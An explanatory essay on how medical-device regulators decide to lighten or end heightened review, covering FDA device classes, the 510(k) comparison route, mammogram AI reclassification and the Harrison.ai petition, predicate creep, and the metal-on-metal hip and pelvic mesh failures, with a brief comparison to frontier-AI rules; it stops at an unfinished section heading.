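# When an AI technique should stop triggering heightened risk review

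## What heightened review is and the ways it can end

Heightened review is scrutiny beyond what ordinary products get. It usually comes before release, and a product's type, novelty or capability triggers it. The regulator eventually has to decide whether to continue it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, made such a decision in January 2020 about software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that the radiologist looks at them again.

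The FDA had approved the first such program, the M 1000 Image Checker from R2 Technology, on June 26, 1998. Because the software was new, it went into the tier that gets the fullest review, and so did its successors. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) proposed moving it down a tier. By then eleven devices had passed the full review, including similar programs for breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. The FDA had recorded three recalls, none of the most serious grade, and one incident report, more than ten years old. The final order, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), made the change. Manufacturers still had to submit each new product before selling it and show that radiologists read images better with it.

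In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to go further and let manufacturers that already had one such product on the market release others without any submission, under certain conditions. The FDA refused in April 2026. It had already lowered the level of review for this kind of software by one step but would not lower it by another, and the reasons for the difference show a good deal about what lighter review requires.

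### Device classes, routes to market and recalls

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Its *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the notice that opened Harrison.ai's request to public comment, sets out the legal definitions. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and proper labelling. Class II devices need more, and the FDA knows enough about the device type to write special controls for it, such as specified performance tests. A device belongs in class III when the FDA knows too little to say that general and special controls would be enough, and the device also supports life, is very important for preventing ill health, or may pose an unreasonable risk.

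The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* outlines three routes to market for these classes. Premarket approval (PMA), the route for class III, requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A 510(k) submission has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. De Novo classification is for a new device that has no predicate but poses risks that general or special controls can handle. Once the FDA grants it, later devices can use that device as their predicate.

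Nearly all medical AI goes through 510(k). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The De Novo grants are few but important, because 22 of them opened product categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 devices by comparing them with earlier ones.

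The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device that violates the law the FDA enforces. A repair, a changed setting or a new label counts, even if nobody sends the product back. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and the FDA then grades them. The grades run in the opposite order to the device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious, with a reasonable chance of death or serious harm, while a class I device is the least risky.

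### How AI rules single out frontier models

Because one general-purpose AI model can serve thousands of uses, rules for these models select them by capability rather than by type, with the amount of computation spent on training as a rough sign of capability. The EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are also trained with very large amounts of computation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's duties as mainly disclosure, including written safety frameworks and incident reports, and notes a separate category for developers with revenue above $500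 million a year. These duties are much lighter than premarket approval, but they count as heightened review here because developers of ordinary models have none of them.

### Four ways heightened review ends

In its 2020 mammogram decision, the FDA reclassified a whole type of product, moving it to a lower class. US law allows this only if the change rests on valid scientific evidence that is publicly available and the agency concludes that the controls of the lower class will give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Every manufacturer of that type of product benefits, including those making one for the first time.

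Exemption goes further, because it removes the duty to submit the product. The elastic bandage is exempt, so no FDA reviewer looks at a new one before it goes on sale, although the manufacturer must still register and label it properly. The FDA can exempt a type of class II device on its own initiative or in response to a petition, if it finds that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. If the agency fails to answer a petition within 180 days, the law treats it as granted, so a type of device can in principle leave premarket review without anyone having judged that this is safe.

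Comparison shortens review for one product at a time. The tier stays the same and the manufacturer still files, but much of the case for the new product rests on its similarity to an old one. As the 96% figure shows, this is by far the most common way for an AI device to avoid the fullest scrutiny. It is also the least visible, because the FDA clears each product without anyone announcing that the technique as a whole has become safe enough.

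Lastly, heightened review can end because a time limit or a threshold lapses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of medicines that regulators watch especially closely, each with a black triangle in its leaflet. The EMA's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* shows that it removed five medicines in July 2026, and the stated reason for all five was that five years had passed since authorisation. The five-year limit applies to medicines listed only because they are new. A medicine listed for another reason, such as an unfinished safety study, stays until its manufacturer has met the conditions, according to a report carried by EU Monitor.

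AI thresholds can lapse in a similar way. Under Article 51, the Commission amends the thresholds as technology changes, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 requires a yearly check on whether its frontier definitions need updating. If a legislature raises a threshold, a model that now falls below it leaves review without any new finding about that model.

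### Novelty and hazard

The European rule treats novelty and unresolved questions as separate grounds for scrutiny, each with its own way of ending. Device law has tended to combine them. A 2014 FDA proposal tried to separate them by dividing class III into five categories. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Proposed Rule* (2014) reports that the first category was for devices with known risks that cannot be controlled, and the second for devices whose balance of risk and benefit is unknown or unfavourable. Experience can move a device out of the second category when that balance is unknown, but it doesn't help a device whose risks are already understood and cannot be controlled.

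Replacement heart valves are an old but dangerous product. Surgeons have implanted them since the 1960s, and Clarivate still lists them among class III devices, because a valve that fails can kill the patient however familiar its design. An elastic bandage woven on a new kind of loom, by contrast, would be novel in technique but about as harmless as existing bandages. The De Novo route is for less trivial devices that also have no predecessor and pose low or moderate risk.

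Mammogram software spent two decades in the top tier, mostly because it was new. Meanwhile, the FDA cleared closely related programs, which mark polyps and lung nodules on CT scans, as class II devices. In its 2018 proposal, the FDA compared the two groups' records of recalls and incident reports, found them similar, and concluded that the controls should be similar too. The hazards it listed were a false mark leading to a needless biopsy, a missed cancer, and use on the wrong patients or with the wrong equipment. All of these were foreseeable in 1998, but by 2018 the agency was more confident that it could write controls for them.

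Frontier AI models are harder to classify because the same training that makes a model new may also make it more capable, and therefore more dangerous. The model is still just as capable when other developers catch up and it is no longer new.

### The argument for lightening review

Put generally, the argument for lighter review needs four premises:

1. Uncertainty about the technique has fallen.
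2. What regulators have learned carries over to new members of the class.
3. The failures that remain will be noticed, and people can reverse them.
4. The effort saved does more good elsewhere.

In its final order, the FDA cited nearly 20 years of experience and ten years without an incident report, and declined a commenter's suggestion that it require manufacturers to collect data after release. But incidents are reported only when someone notices them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) looked for effects that no one would report. It compared about 496,000 mammograms that US radiologists had read with computer-aided detection software between 2003 and 2009 with about 130,000 read without it, and checked the results against cancer registries. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the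 software, which was costing over $400 million a year, and 87.3% without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the catch rate was lower with the software (83.3% against 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup.

The study was observational, so differences between the clinics may have affected its findings. Still, those findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of reported problems meant the software was working. Researchers were in a sense less uncertain about the software's benefit, but what they had learned was discouraging.

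Newer software looks much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%, and it did not increase the number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. This is good evidence for one system in one country's programme. The difference between the older and newer results also counts somewhat against the second premise, because a regulator could have learned little about the newer software from the older, even though both were built for the same task.

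Harrison.ai's petition depended heavily on that second premise. Under it, a manufacturer with one clearance could have released other products in the same group of device types, provided it monitored them after release and trained users. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports the FDA's response that a past clearance shows that one device matched one predicate, not that the manufacturer will be competent at the next task, which may need different data and a different standard of truth. The FDA added that, over several years, it had put every submission in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of performance testing or its results, and that many of those manufacturers already had a clearance.

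Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every submission stalls, the evidence requirements themselves deserve a closer look. Which interpretation is right depends on how many holds came from poor results and how many from disputes over method, and the published accounts give no breakdown. Independent evidence tends to support the FDA's interpretation, though. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of how well such software separates cancers from healthy images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score is 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96, which is too wide to assume that the next product or hospital will do as well as the last.

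The petition also claimed that radiologists readily detect changes that make the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, and this seems to be the strongest part of its reply. When the software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, often only a biopsy can settle whether the mark was right. When it misses a cancer, the error may surface months later, if anyone connects the diagnosis to the earlier miss at all. Lehman and colleagues had to follow women for up to a year and link their records to tumour registries. A recall can correct the software everywhere, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient whose tumour grew for months undetected.

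The fourth premise gets the least scrutiny. The FDA said in its 2018 proposal that a 510(k) costs manufacturers less than a PMA and usually brings devices to patients sooner. Reviewers' time is also scarce, as Alshahrani's count of AI authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Hours spent on a familiar product would plausibly do more good on an unfamiliar one. But neither point shows that reviewers will spend them that way, and a saving to the manufacturer is not the same as a saving to the agency.

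A move to a lower tier can be justified despite some weakness in the second and third premises, because each new product must still pass a test before sale. An exemption removes that test, so the same weakness would rule it out. This largely explains why the FDA said yes in 2020 and no in 2026, although Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the petition's request.

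### Releasing too early and too late

A regulator can err in two directions. If it releases a technique from review too early, it first harms the people exposed to the product, such as women whose cancers radiologists miss or who have biopsies they did not need. Insurers and the public also pay, as they did for years for mammogram software with no measurable benefit. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had this error in mind when it called the proposed exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful", though it accepted that the petition identified real problems.

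If the regulator releases a technique from heightened review too late, manufacturers pay for the longer review and patients go without a helpful product. Harrison.ai, which has an obvious interest in earlier release, cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. The extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the MASAI trial give some idea of the stakes. That would be 140 per 100,000 women screened if the result held elsewhere, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm, which the trial did not measure.

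With mammogram software, the victims of early release and the victims of delay were both hard to see. Nobody files a report about a cancer that an unavailable program would have found, but hardly anyone filed reports about the available program either, and it took a study of more than 600,000 mammograms to show that it was not helping. The software therefore only half fits the common assumption that regulators lean towards caution because the victims of early release are easier to see than the victims of delay.

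A frontier AI model released with too little review can harm people who never used it and had nothing to gain from its release, whereas a patient who risks a faulty device also stands to gain from a good one. Excessive review mostly burdens the model's developer and would-be users.

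## How a device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA cleared 2,895 devices by comparing them with earlier ones and approved 44 on direct evidence. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) describes this gap as typical. Congress had not planned for it when it created the comparison route, known as 510(k), in 1976 to cover a transition. Much of what seems odd about the route today dates from then.

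### A temporary measure that stayed

When Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976, many devices were already on sale. The FDA was to sort the existing types into the three classes, while new devices would go into class III automatically. That rule alone would have favoured existing sellers, because a new company with a near-identical product would have faced full review. Congress therefore made an exception for new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to a type already on the market. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, describes the arrangement as a short-term expedient in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA.

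The FDA took 14 years to sort the existing device types into classes. It was also supposed to write performance standards for class II devices but issued very few, and it lacked the staff to put every new device through premarket approval. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, describe the resulting pressure to make the exception fit most new products. Congress had left "substantially equivalent" undefined, and the FDA published no working definition until 1986. The agency read the phrase broadly and let manufacturers compare a new device with one that had itself been cleared by comparison, a practice known as piggybacking.

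The Institute of Medicine recounts that by 1989 the agency was worried a court would reject this reading, so it asked Congress to endorse its position. Congress did so in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which put the FDA's definition into the statute. A manufacturer no longer had to link its product to one sold before 1976. It could also improve on the predicate without risking a finding that the two were not equivalent.

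Devices with no counterpart still had to go through premarket approval, even if their risks were modest. In the mid-1980s, companies developed machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body. The nearest older device was a steel-jawed instrument that a surgeon passed into the bladder to crush stones. The FDA rejected the comparison, required premarket approval, and moved the machines to class II only after experience with them had accumulated in public. Congress added the De Novo route for such cases in 1997, but a manufacturer first had to file a 510(k) and have the FDA reject it. Tepha made an absorbable suture from a material that genetically engineered cells produce. The FDA rejected its 510(k) in November 2005 and granted De Novo classification in February 2007. Since 2012, manufacturers have been able to apply for De Novo classification directly.

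### The test, step by step

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the questions that reviewers ask, in order.

| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the earlier device a valid predicate? | If not, the new device is not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the two have the same intended use? | If not, the new device is not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | If so, the FDA clears the device; if not, the review continues |
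| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | If so, the new device is not equivalent |
| 5a | Are there acceptable methods for testing the effect of the differences? | If not, the new device is not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data show equivalence? | If so, the FDA clears the device |

A device that fails at step 1, 2 or 4 stays in class III, and its manufacturer needs premarket approval or a De Novo classification. If the only problem is missing or weak data, the manufacturer can file a new 510(k) with better data.

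A predicate can be a device lawfully sold before May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, one that the FDA has reclassified from class III to a lower class, or one authorized through the 510(k) or De Novo route. The law excludes a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but a device can qualify even if it is old, outclassed or no longer sold. The Institute of Medicine cites an FDA estimate that 29% of cleared devices either never went on sale or have since left the market, and any of these can still serve as a predicate. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, and the FDA cannot require a better one.

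Manufacturers tend to pick recent predicates, because a device that differs more from its predicate needs more testing. In Shapiro's sample of 200 clearances, the median age of the predicates was 53 months, although the oldest had been cleared more than 29 years earlier. The FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* includes a section on predicates without a design-related recall. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as a draft and as "under construction".

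A device's **intended use** is its general purpose, while its "indications for use" name the disease and the patients. The indications can differ from the predicate's so long as the purpose stays the same, but telling a new indication from a new purpose is partly a matter of judgement. The FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. If the manufacturer wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the device still does much the same thing, but the surgeon has to make a complex maze of scars, and someone has to find out whether patients get better. The FDA treats this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval.

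The FDA has wide discretion in deciding whether two devices have the same intended use. Cytori Therapeutics made devices that extract stem cells from fat, and compared them with devices that collect cells from blood and bone marrow. The company said both were meant to obtain cells from tissue. The FDA defined the use by the kind of tissue, which made the uses different, and in 2013 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency. Even so, the FDA attributes only about 10% of its findings of non-equivalence to a new intended use.

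**Technology.** Very few new devices are identical to their predicates, so most of the review happens at steps 4 and 5. The FDA defines a "different question" as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. For example, hospitals use indicators to check whether a steriliser has worked. The older kind contains bacterial spores and changes colour or glows if any survive. A newer kind uses genetically engineered spores and glows when an added gene is active. It has the same purpose, but surviving bacteria that lack enough copies of the gene would give no signal, and the hospital would mistake a contaminated load for a sterile one. The older indicator did not raise this concern, so the FDA would find the new one not equivalent.

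By contrast, reviewers of a knee implant with a new coating would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone, as they did with older coatings. Testing at step 5 would show whether the answers differ.

Kessler and Phillips point out that the FDA interprets new questions as new *types* of question, which lets many more devices through to the testing stage. About 15% of the class II and III submissions that the agency decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of these equivalent, according to the Institute of Medicine. The 99.5% figure makes step 4 look like more of a formality than it is, since it leaves out submissions that manufacturers withdraw, often because they cannot do the tests the FDA wants or because the results are poor. The true failure rate must be higher, though it is hard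 to say by how much.

Congress allows the FDA to ask only for the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence. Reviewers therefore start with the written description, then consider laboratory tests, then animal studies, and turn to studies in patients when these are not enough. In 2014 the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions, but a different office handled radiology, so this figure is weak evidence about AI. The FDA's examples suggest that software is more likely to need clinical data, because a change in how a program analyses a patient's anatomy may need testing on patients.

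The FDA accepts more limited testing for device types with a long record of safe use and a well-understood mechanism, and may ask for more testing if reports of harm build up. Review can therefore become lighter or heavier while a device's class stays the same.

### Using more than one earlier device

A manufacturer can cite several predicates if each has the same intended use as the new device. A dialysis catheter, for example, might combine the external section of one cleared catheter with the tip of another. The FDA no longer accepts a "split predicate", where the manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. Otherwise a company could find a match for almost any device by choosing a separate predicate for each. The Institute of Medicine reports that an internal FDA analysis found more adverse-event reports, on average, for devices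 whose submissions cited more than five predicates. Those devices may have been more complicated, so the finding does not show that the extra predicates caused the adverse events.

A device with a different use can still serve as a "reference device", but only after the new device has passed step 4. Suppose a hip implant already has the coating that the knee manufacturer wants to use. The manufacturer can borrow the methods for testing the coating if it explains why they suit a knee, but it still needs another knee implant as its predicate. Tepha did something similar before the FDA had settled these terms, when it listed its earlier suture among five predicates for a surgical mesh of the same material. Kessler and Phillips note that a suture cannot really be a predicate for a mesh, but they consider comparing the materials good science.

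### How AI uses the route

The 510(k) route accounts for 96.2% of AI authorisations overall, and its share has grown. By Alshahrani's count, 26% of the AI devices on the FDA's list that were authorised before 2016 came through De Novo or premarket approval, compared with 2.9% of those authorised from 2023 to mid-2026. This is roughly what one would expect when every clearance adds a possible predicate. In radiology, which had AI products early, only 1.5% of authorisations came through the other two routes, compared with 11.2% in the rest of medicine.

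In 2018 the FDA used a De Novo grant to classify a program that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. It gave this type of software its own product code, the three-letter label under which it files each kind of device. Since then, 27 groups of manufacturers have received another 85 clearances under that code. These are nearly half of the 181 clearances that have followed De Novo grants, but those 181 are only 11.7% of AI clearances. The rest fall under codes that no De Novo grant on the list created, including the codes for CT and ultrasound machines with built-in AI.

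### An invented stroke program

Suppose a company has written a new stroke-alert program. It examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and sends an alert when it suspects a blockage, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The company chooses a rival's cleared product as its predicate. The rival trained its neural network on scans that specialists had labelled one at a time. The company trained its own network first on a million unlabelled scans and then on a few thousand labelled ones.

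The training method doesn't affect the first two steps. The rival's product is a lawful predicate however either network was trained, and the FDA judges intended use from the proposed labelling, which describes what the program is for. A change in the labelling could matter much more. If the company claimed that scans without an alert could safely wait until morning, doctors would rely on the program to rule out a stroke, and the FDA might well call that a new use.

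Reviewers consider training at step 3. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA staff, lists the details reviewers find useful: the inputs, the network's layers, how developers trained and tuned it, and any reuse of an earlier model. These details help reviewers decide how to test the program and whether it is likely to perform as well on other scanners and patients. In this case they would probably conclude that the technology differs.

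At step 4, reviewers would ask how many blockages the program misses, how often it raises a false alarm and how quickly the alert arrives. The same questions applied to the rival's product, so the unusual training would probably not raise a different one. A program that kept learning from each hospital's scans after sale would be a harder case, because the version in use would drift away from the one the company had tested. A predicate with a fixed network never had that problem.

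Training also affects which scans the company can use for testing at step 5. Petrick and colleagues want the test patients and hospitals to be different from those in the training data, since a network can score well on familiar data and badly on other data. This is fairly easy to check if the network was trained on a few thousand labelled scans. It is harder with a million scans from many sources, because the company has to show that none of its test patients is among them, perhaps under another file name.

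The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the rival's program catches 88% of blockages, and the new one catches 180 out of 200, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the new program runs from about 85% to 93%, so it could still be somewhat worse than the rival's. The company may need more scans of strokes, which are harder to collect than normal scans.

So an unfamiliar training method would require more explanation and more careful testing, but it probably would not disqualify this program from the 510(k) route. The program would still have to pass the test if its training method were familiar. Once it was cleared, the next company could use it as a predicate, and small differences can add up over many comparisons.

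### What a clearance establishes

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that no reform could turn the route into a real test of safety and effectiveness before sale while a new device only had to match some previously cleared one. Its main argument was that nobody had systematically assessed the individual products on sale in 1976, although expert panels had classified the device types by risk. If the first device in a chain of comparisons was never shown to be safe and effective, showing that later devices are as good does not establish much. The committee recommended replacing the route with one that would assess safety and effectiveness directly, before and after sale, once the FDA had gathered enough information to design it.

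The committee thought the available information was too poor to support confident conclusions in either direction. It did not believe there was a public-health crisis or suggest that any particular cleared device was unsafe, and it accepted that long use in clinics gave some reassurance about the older devices.

Shapiro, a Washington lawyer who practises in this field, thinks the committee described a system that no longer existed. The committee relied heavily on the law as Congress designed it in 1976 and on a Supreme Court case about a pacemaker wire that the FDA had cleared in 1982. Since 1990 the statute has required a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as one lawfully on the market, and submissions can now run to thousands of pages of data. Shapiro also argues that comparison rightly focuses review on what has changed. As in common law, each clearance sets a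 precedent that later applicants can build on. But under premarket approval, the FDA generally cannot rely on one company's data when it reviews another's product, so each applicant has to produce its own.

Shapiro seems right that a modern 510(k) review deals with safety and effectiveness. But the standard is still relative, so a new device need not do much good if its predicate doesn't. A new mammogram program as effective as the older ones Lehman and colleagues studied would be equivalent to them, however little it helped radiologists. Special controls can add a fixed standard, as the FDA's 2020 controls did for mammogram software.

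The committee's objection is stronger where the FDA has written no such controls. Kessler and Phillips counted 547 clearances of surgical mesh over 34 years, during which the FDA did not prioritize either performance standards or special controls for it. By 2014 the agency was proposing to move mesh for one kind of pelvic repair up to class III. The objection is weaker for AI products that descend from a De Novo grant, because the FDA examined the first device of the type in detail and wrote controls on that basis. But most AI clearances do not have that origin, as the 11.7% figure shows. Some of these have special controls from elsewhere, as mammogram software does.

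The argument for concentrating on what has changed is also weaker for AI than for most devices. Shapiro's case assumes that aspects of a device, such as its electrical safety, materials and mechanical strength, can be assessed separately. A new coating on a knee implant leaves the hinge as it was, but retraining a neural network can alter its output on any scan, including those the old version read correctly, so the company has to test the whole program again. Mainly the list of questions and the methods for answering them carry over from the predicate. These are still useful, but they save less work than the common-law comparison suggests.

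Both sides complain about the records. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA's data systems could not trace the chain of decisions behind a current clearance. Shapiro objects that manufacturers write the public summaries and tend to be vague about their testing. Shapiro wants the FDA to publish its reviewers' memoranda, as its radiology and laboratory-test office had been doing since 2004.

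## Predicate creep, or how accepted differences add up

Predicate creep is the build-up of individually acceptable differences over a chain of 510(k) comparisons. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, trace it to changes such as those in materials, power sources and the part of the body treated. The FDA accepts one change, the altered device becomes a predicate, and the next manufacturer compares its own device with that one. After enough rounds, a new device may bear little resemblance to the last one in the chain that was supported by direct scientific evidence.

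Function creep is a separate problem, in which a company markets a device for uses outside its clearance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found nearly a fifth of AI devices sold in the US were marketed with unreviewed capabilities. This can happen with the first device of its type, without a chain of predicates. The FDA can respond to function creep by enforcing the clearance it has already given, but predicate creep can happen even if every company obeys the rules.

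Citing several predicates is a separate practice because it happens within one submission, but it can make creep faster. The FDA cleared the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, in 2009. Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped its ancestry and found 50 devices under 15 product codes, including forceps, ultrasonic shears, probes that freeze tissue and a robotic arm for positioning a camera. A manufacturer that combines features of several familiar devices can reach an unfamiliar one in fewer steps than it could by citing one predicate at a time.

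### Why "similar enough" does not carry along a chain

If one device is exactly as accurate as a second, and the second is exactly as accurate as a third, then the first is exactly as accurate as the third. This makes "exactly as accurate" a transitive relation. "Nearly as accurate" is not transitive, because small gaps in the same direction can add up.

If reviewers could apply the statutory standard exactly, each device would be as safe and effective as its predicate, and no chain of devices could get worse. But no finite study can show that two devices perform identically, so reviewers have to tolerate some uncertainty. The invented stroke program, for example, could score slightly better than its rival in the test and still be slightly worse in practice.

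Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of *s*, the percentage of true cases it catches, and reviewers accept a loss of up to *d* percentage points at each step. After *n* steps, the lowest sensitivity that can pass is *s* − *nd*. The table illustrates this with a starting sensitivity of 90% and an allowance of 2 points, which is not an FDA rule. It spaces the generations 2.2 years apart because Almarie and colleagues found that this was the median age of the predicates behind AI devices cleared in 2024.

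| Generation | Years after the original | Sensitivity | Loss against predicate | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 90% | none | none |
| 1 | 2.2 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 4.4 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 6.6 | 84% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 8.8 | 82% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 11 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every device passes its comparison, yet over 11 years the number of missed cases rises from 10 to 20 in every 100. The same decline would take 22 years if each predicate were 53 months old, the median age in Shapiro's sample of devices in general.

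This worst case is probably not typical. Companies have reasons to improve their products, and if gains were as common as losses, they would partly cancel out. With random steps of 2 points up or down, the typical change after five generations would be about 4.5 points in either direction. A steady decline would need a consistent cause. For example, hospitals may notice false alarms every day but seldom learn about missed cases, so manufacturers keep giving up a little sensitivity to reduce false alarms.

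Statisticians who design drug trials call this problem biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a margin set in advance. If each treatment that passes becomes the comparator for the next trial, the losses can add up until a treatment no better than a placebo passes. The usual defence is to choose a comparator whose benefit over placebo is well established, and to set a margin smaller than that benefit. The 510(k) test has no general rule of this kind, since applicants can use any lawful predicate with the same intended use.

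### The metal-on-metal hip

Most artificial hips have a metal ball that moves in a plastic socket. In the ASR hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, both parts were metal. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, which normally requires premarket approval, but the law let some older class III types use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or wrote a rule requiring approval. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, counted 19 such types still waiting for the FDA to do either in December 2012, 36 years after Congress created the route.

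The FDA cleared the first ASR system for total hip replacement in August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) describes a one-piece socket and a ball, both made of the same cobalt-chromium alloy, and a sleeve that joins the ball to the stem in the thighbone. DePuy compared these with the liners of its Pinnacle metal-on-metal socket, a metal hip system from Wright Medical and the sleeves from an older DePuy product. It claimed equivalence based on similar design, materials and intended use. The summary has no test results, though the full submission may have included some.

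In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, with the 2005 system now serving as a predicate alongside six other products. In its submission, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, DePuy described the change as an addition of larger sizes and supplied no clinical data. The new sockets measured 64 to 70 millimetres across, up from a previous maximum of 62.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 balls and sleeves. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace ASR hips unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% had to be replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants. DePuy withdrew the hip in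 Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. Redberg said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that the implants could release chromium into the blood, with unknown effects, and that patients faced the disability of a second, third or fourth operation.

The ASR XL's 95 ancestors show how far it was from any original evidence, but they don't show which change caused the failures. The combination of parts may matter more than the length of the predicate chain. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that the ASR XL combined three features that DePuy had matched to different predicates, and a physician writing for GeriPal complains that the company never had to prove that the parts worked together. Lefkovich and Rothenberg call this a case of "split predicates", but the ASR's predicates were all hip components,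 so the FDA's ban on split predicates would probably not have stopped it.

The 2008 clearance also cannot explain the failures that the registries found. A hip that had been in place for five years by 2010 was implanted around 2005, and DePuy had introduced its first ASR hip in Europe in 2003, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. In 2008, the FDA allowed more sizes of a design that surgeons were already implanting. Results from patients who already had the hip would have been much better evidence than its ancestry, but the comparison did not require DePuy to provide them.

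Hip implants are also closely related, so a difference the FDA accepts once can spread widely. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* mapped 2,118 hip devices authorised between 1976 and 2020 and found that one device could have up to 242 descendants.

### Surgical mesh

Arguably the most important change with mesh was where surgeons put it. They had used Mersilene, a polyester mesh, to repair hernias since 1954, and the FDA cleared it in 1985. In 1996 the agency cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling for use in the pelvic floor, with Mersilene as its predicate. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene there. Both products reinforce weak tissue, which counts as the same general purpose if described broadly enough.

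Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, searched FDA databases and found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately relied on equivalence to Mersilene and ProteGen. None of the submissions included clinical trial evidence. For the 29 mesh products they could match to a later randomised trial, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case after 14 years.

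By then many women had the implants. Complications included mesh wearing through the vaginal wall, infections and perforated organs. A systematic review cited by Heneghan and colleagues found that permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely to return, but women who receive it have more repeat operations and more bladder damage. In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study their products. They responded to 79 of the 119 orders by ceasing to sell the device, so they never produced most of the missing evidence.

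ProteGen left the market after its complication rates rose, but *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes how the device's clearance later supported several meshes for prolapse.

A bad ancestor does not necessarily produce bad descendants. The clearances that cite ProteGen include a 1998 tape for supporting the urethra, and Heneghan and colleagues accept that slings placed under the middle of the urethra appear safe and effective against urinary incontinence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* adds that poor surgical technique may have caused some of the complications. The FDA could not tell from the two original products which of their 61 descendants would work, because that depended on the site, the shape of the mesh and the operation, and only studies in patients could have settled it.

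### The ancestry of AI devices

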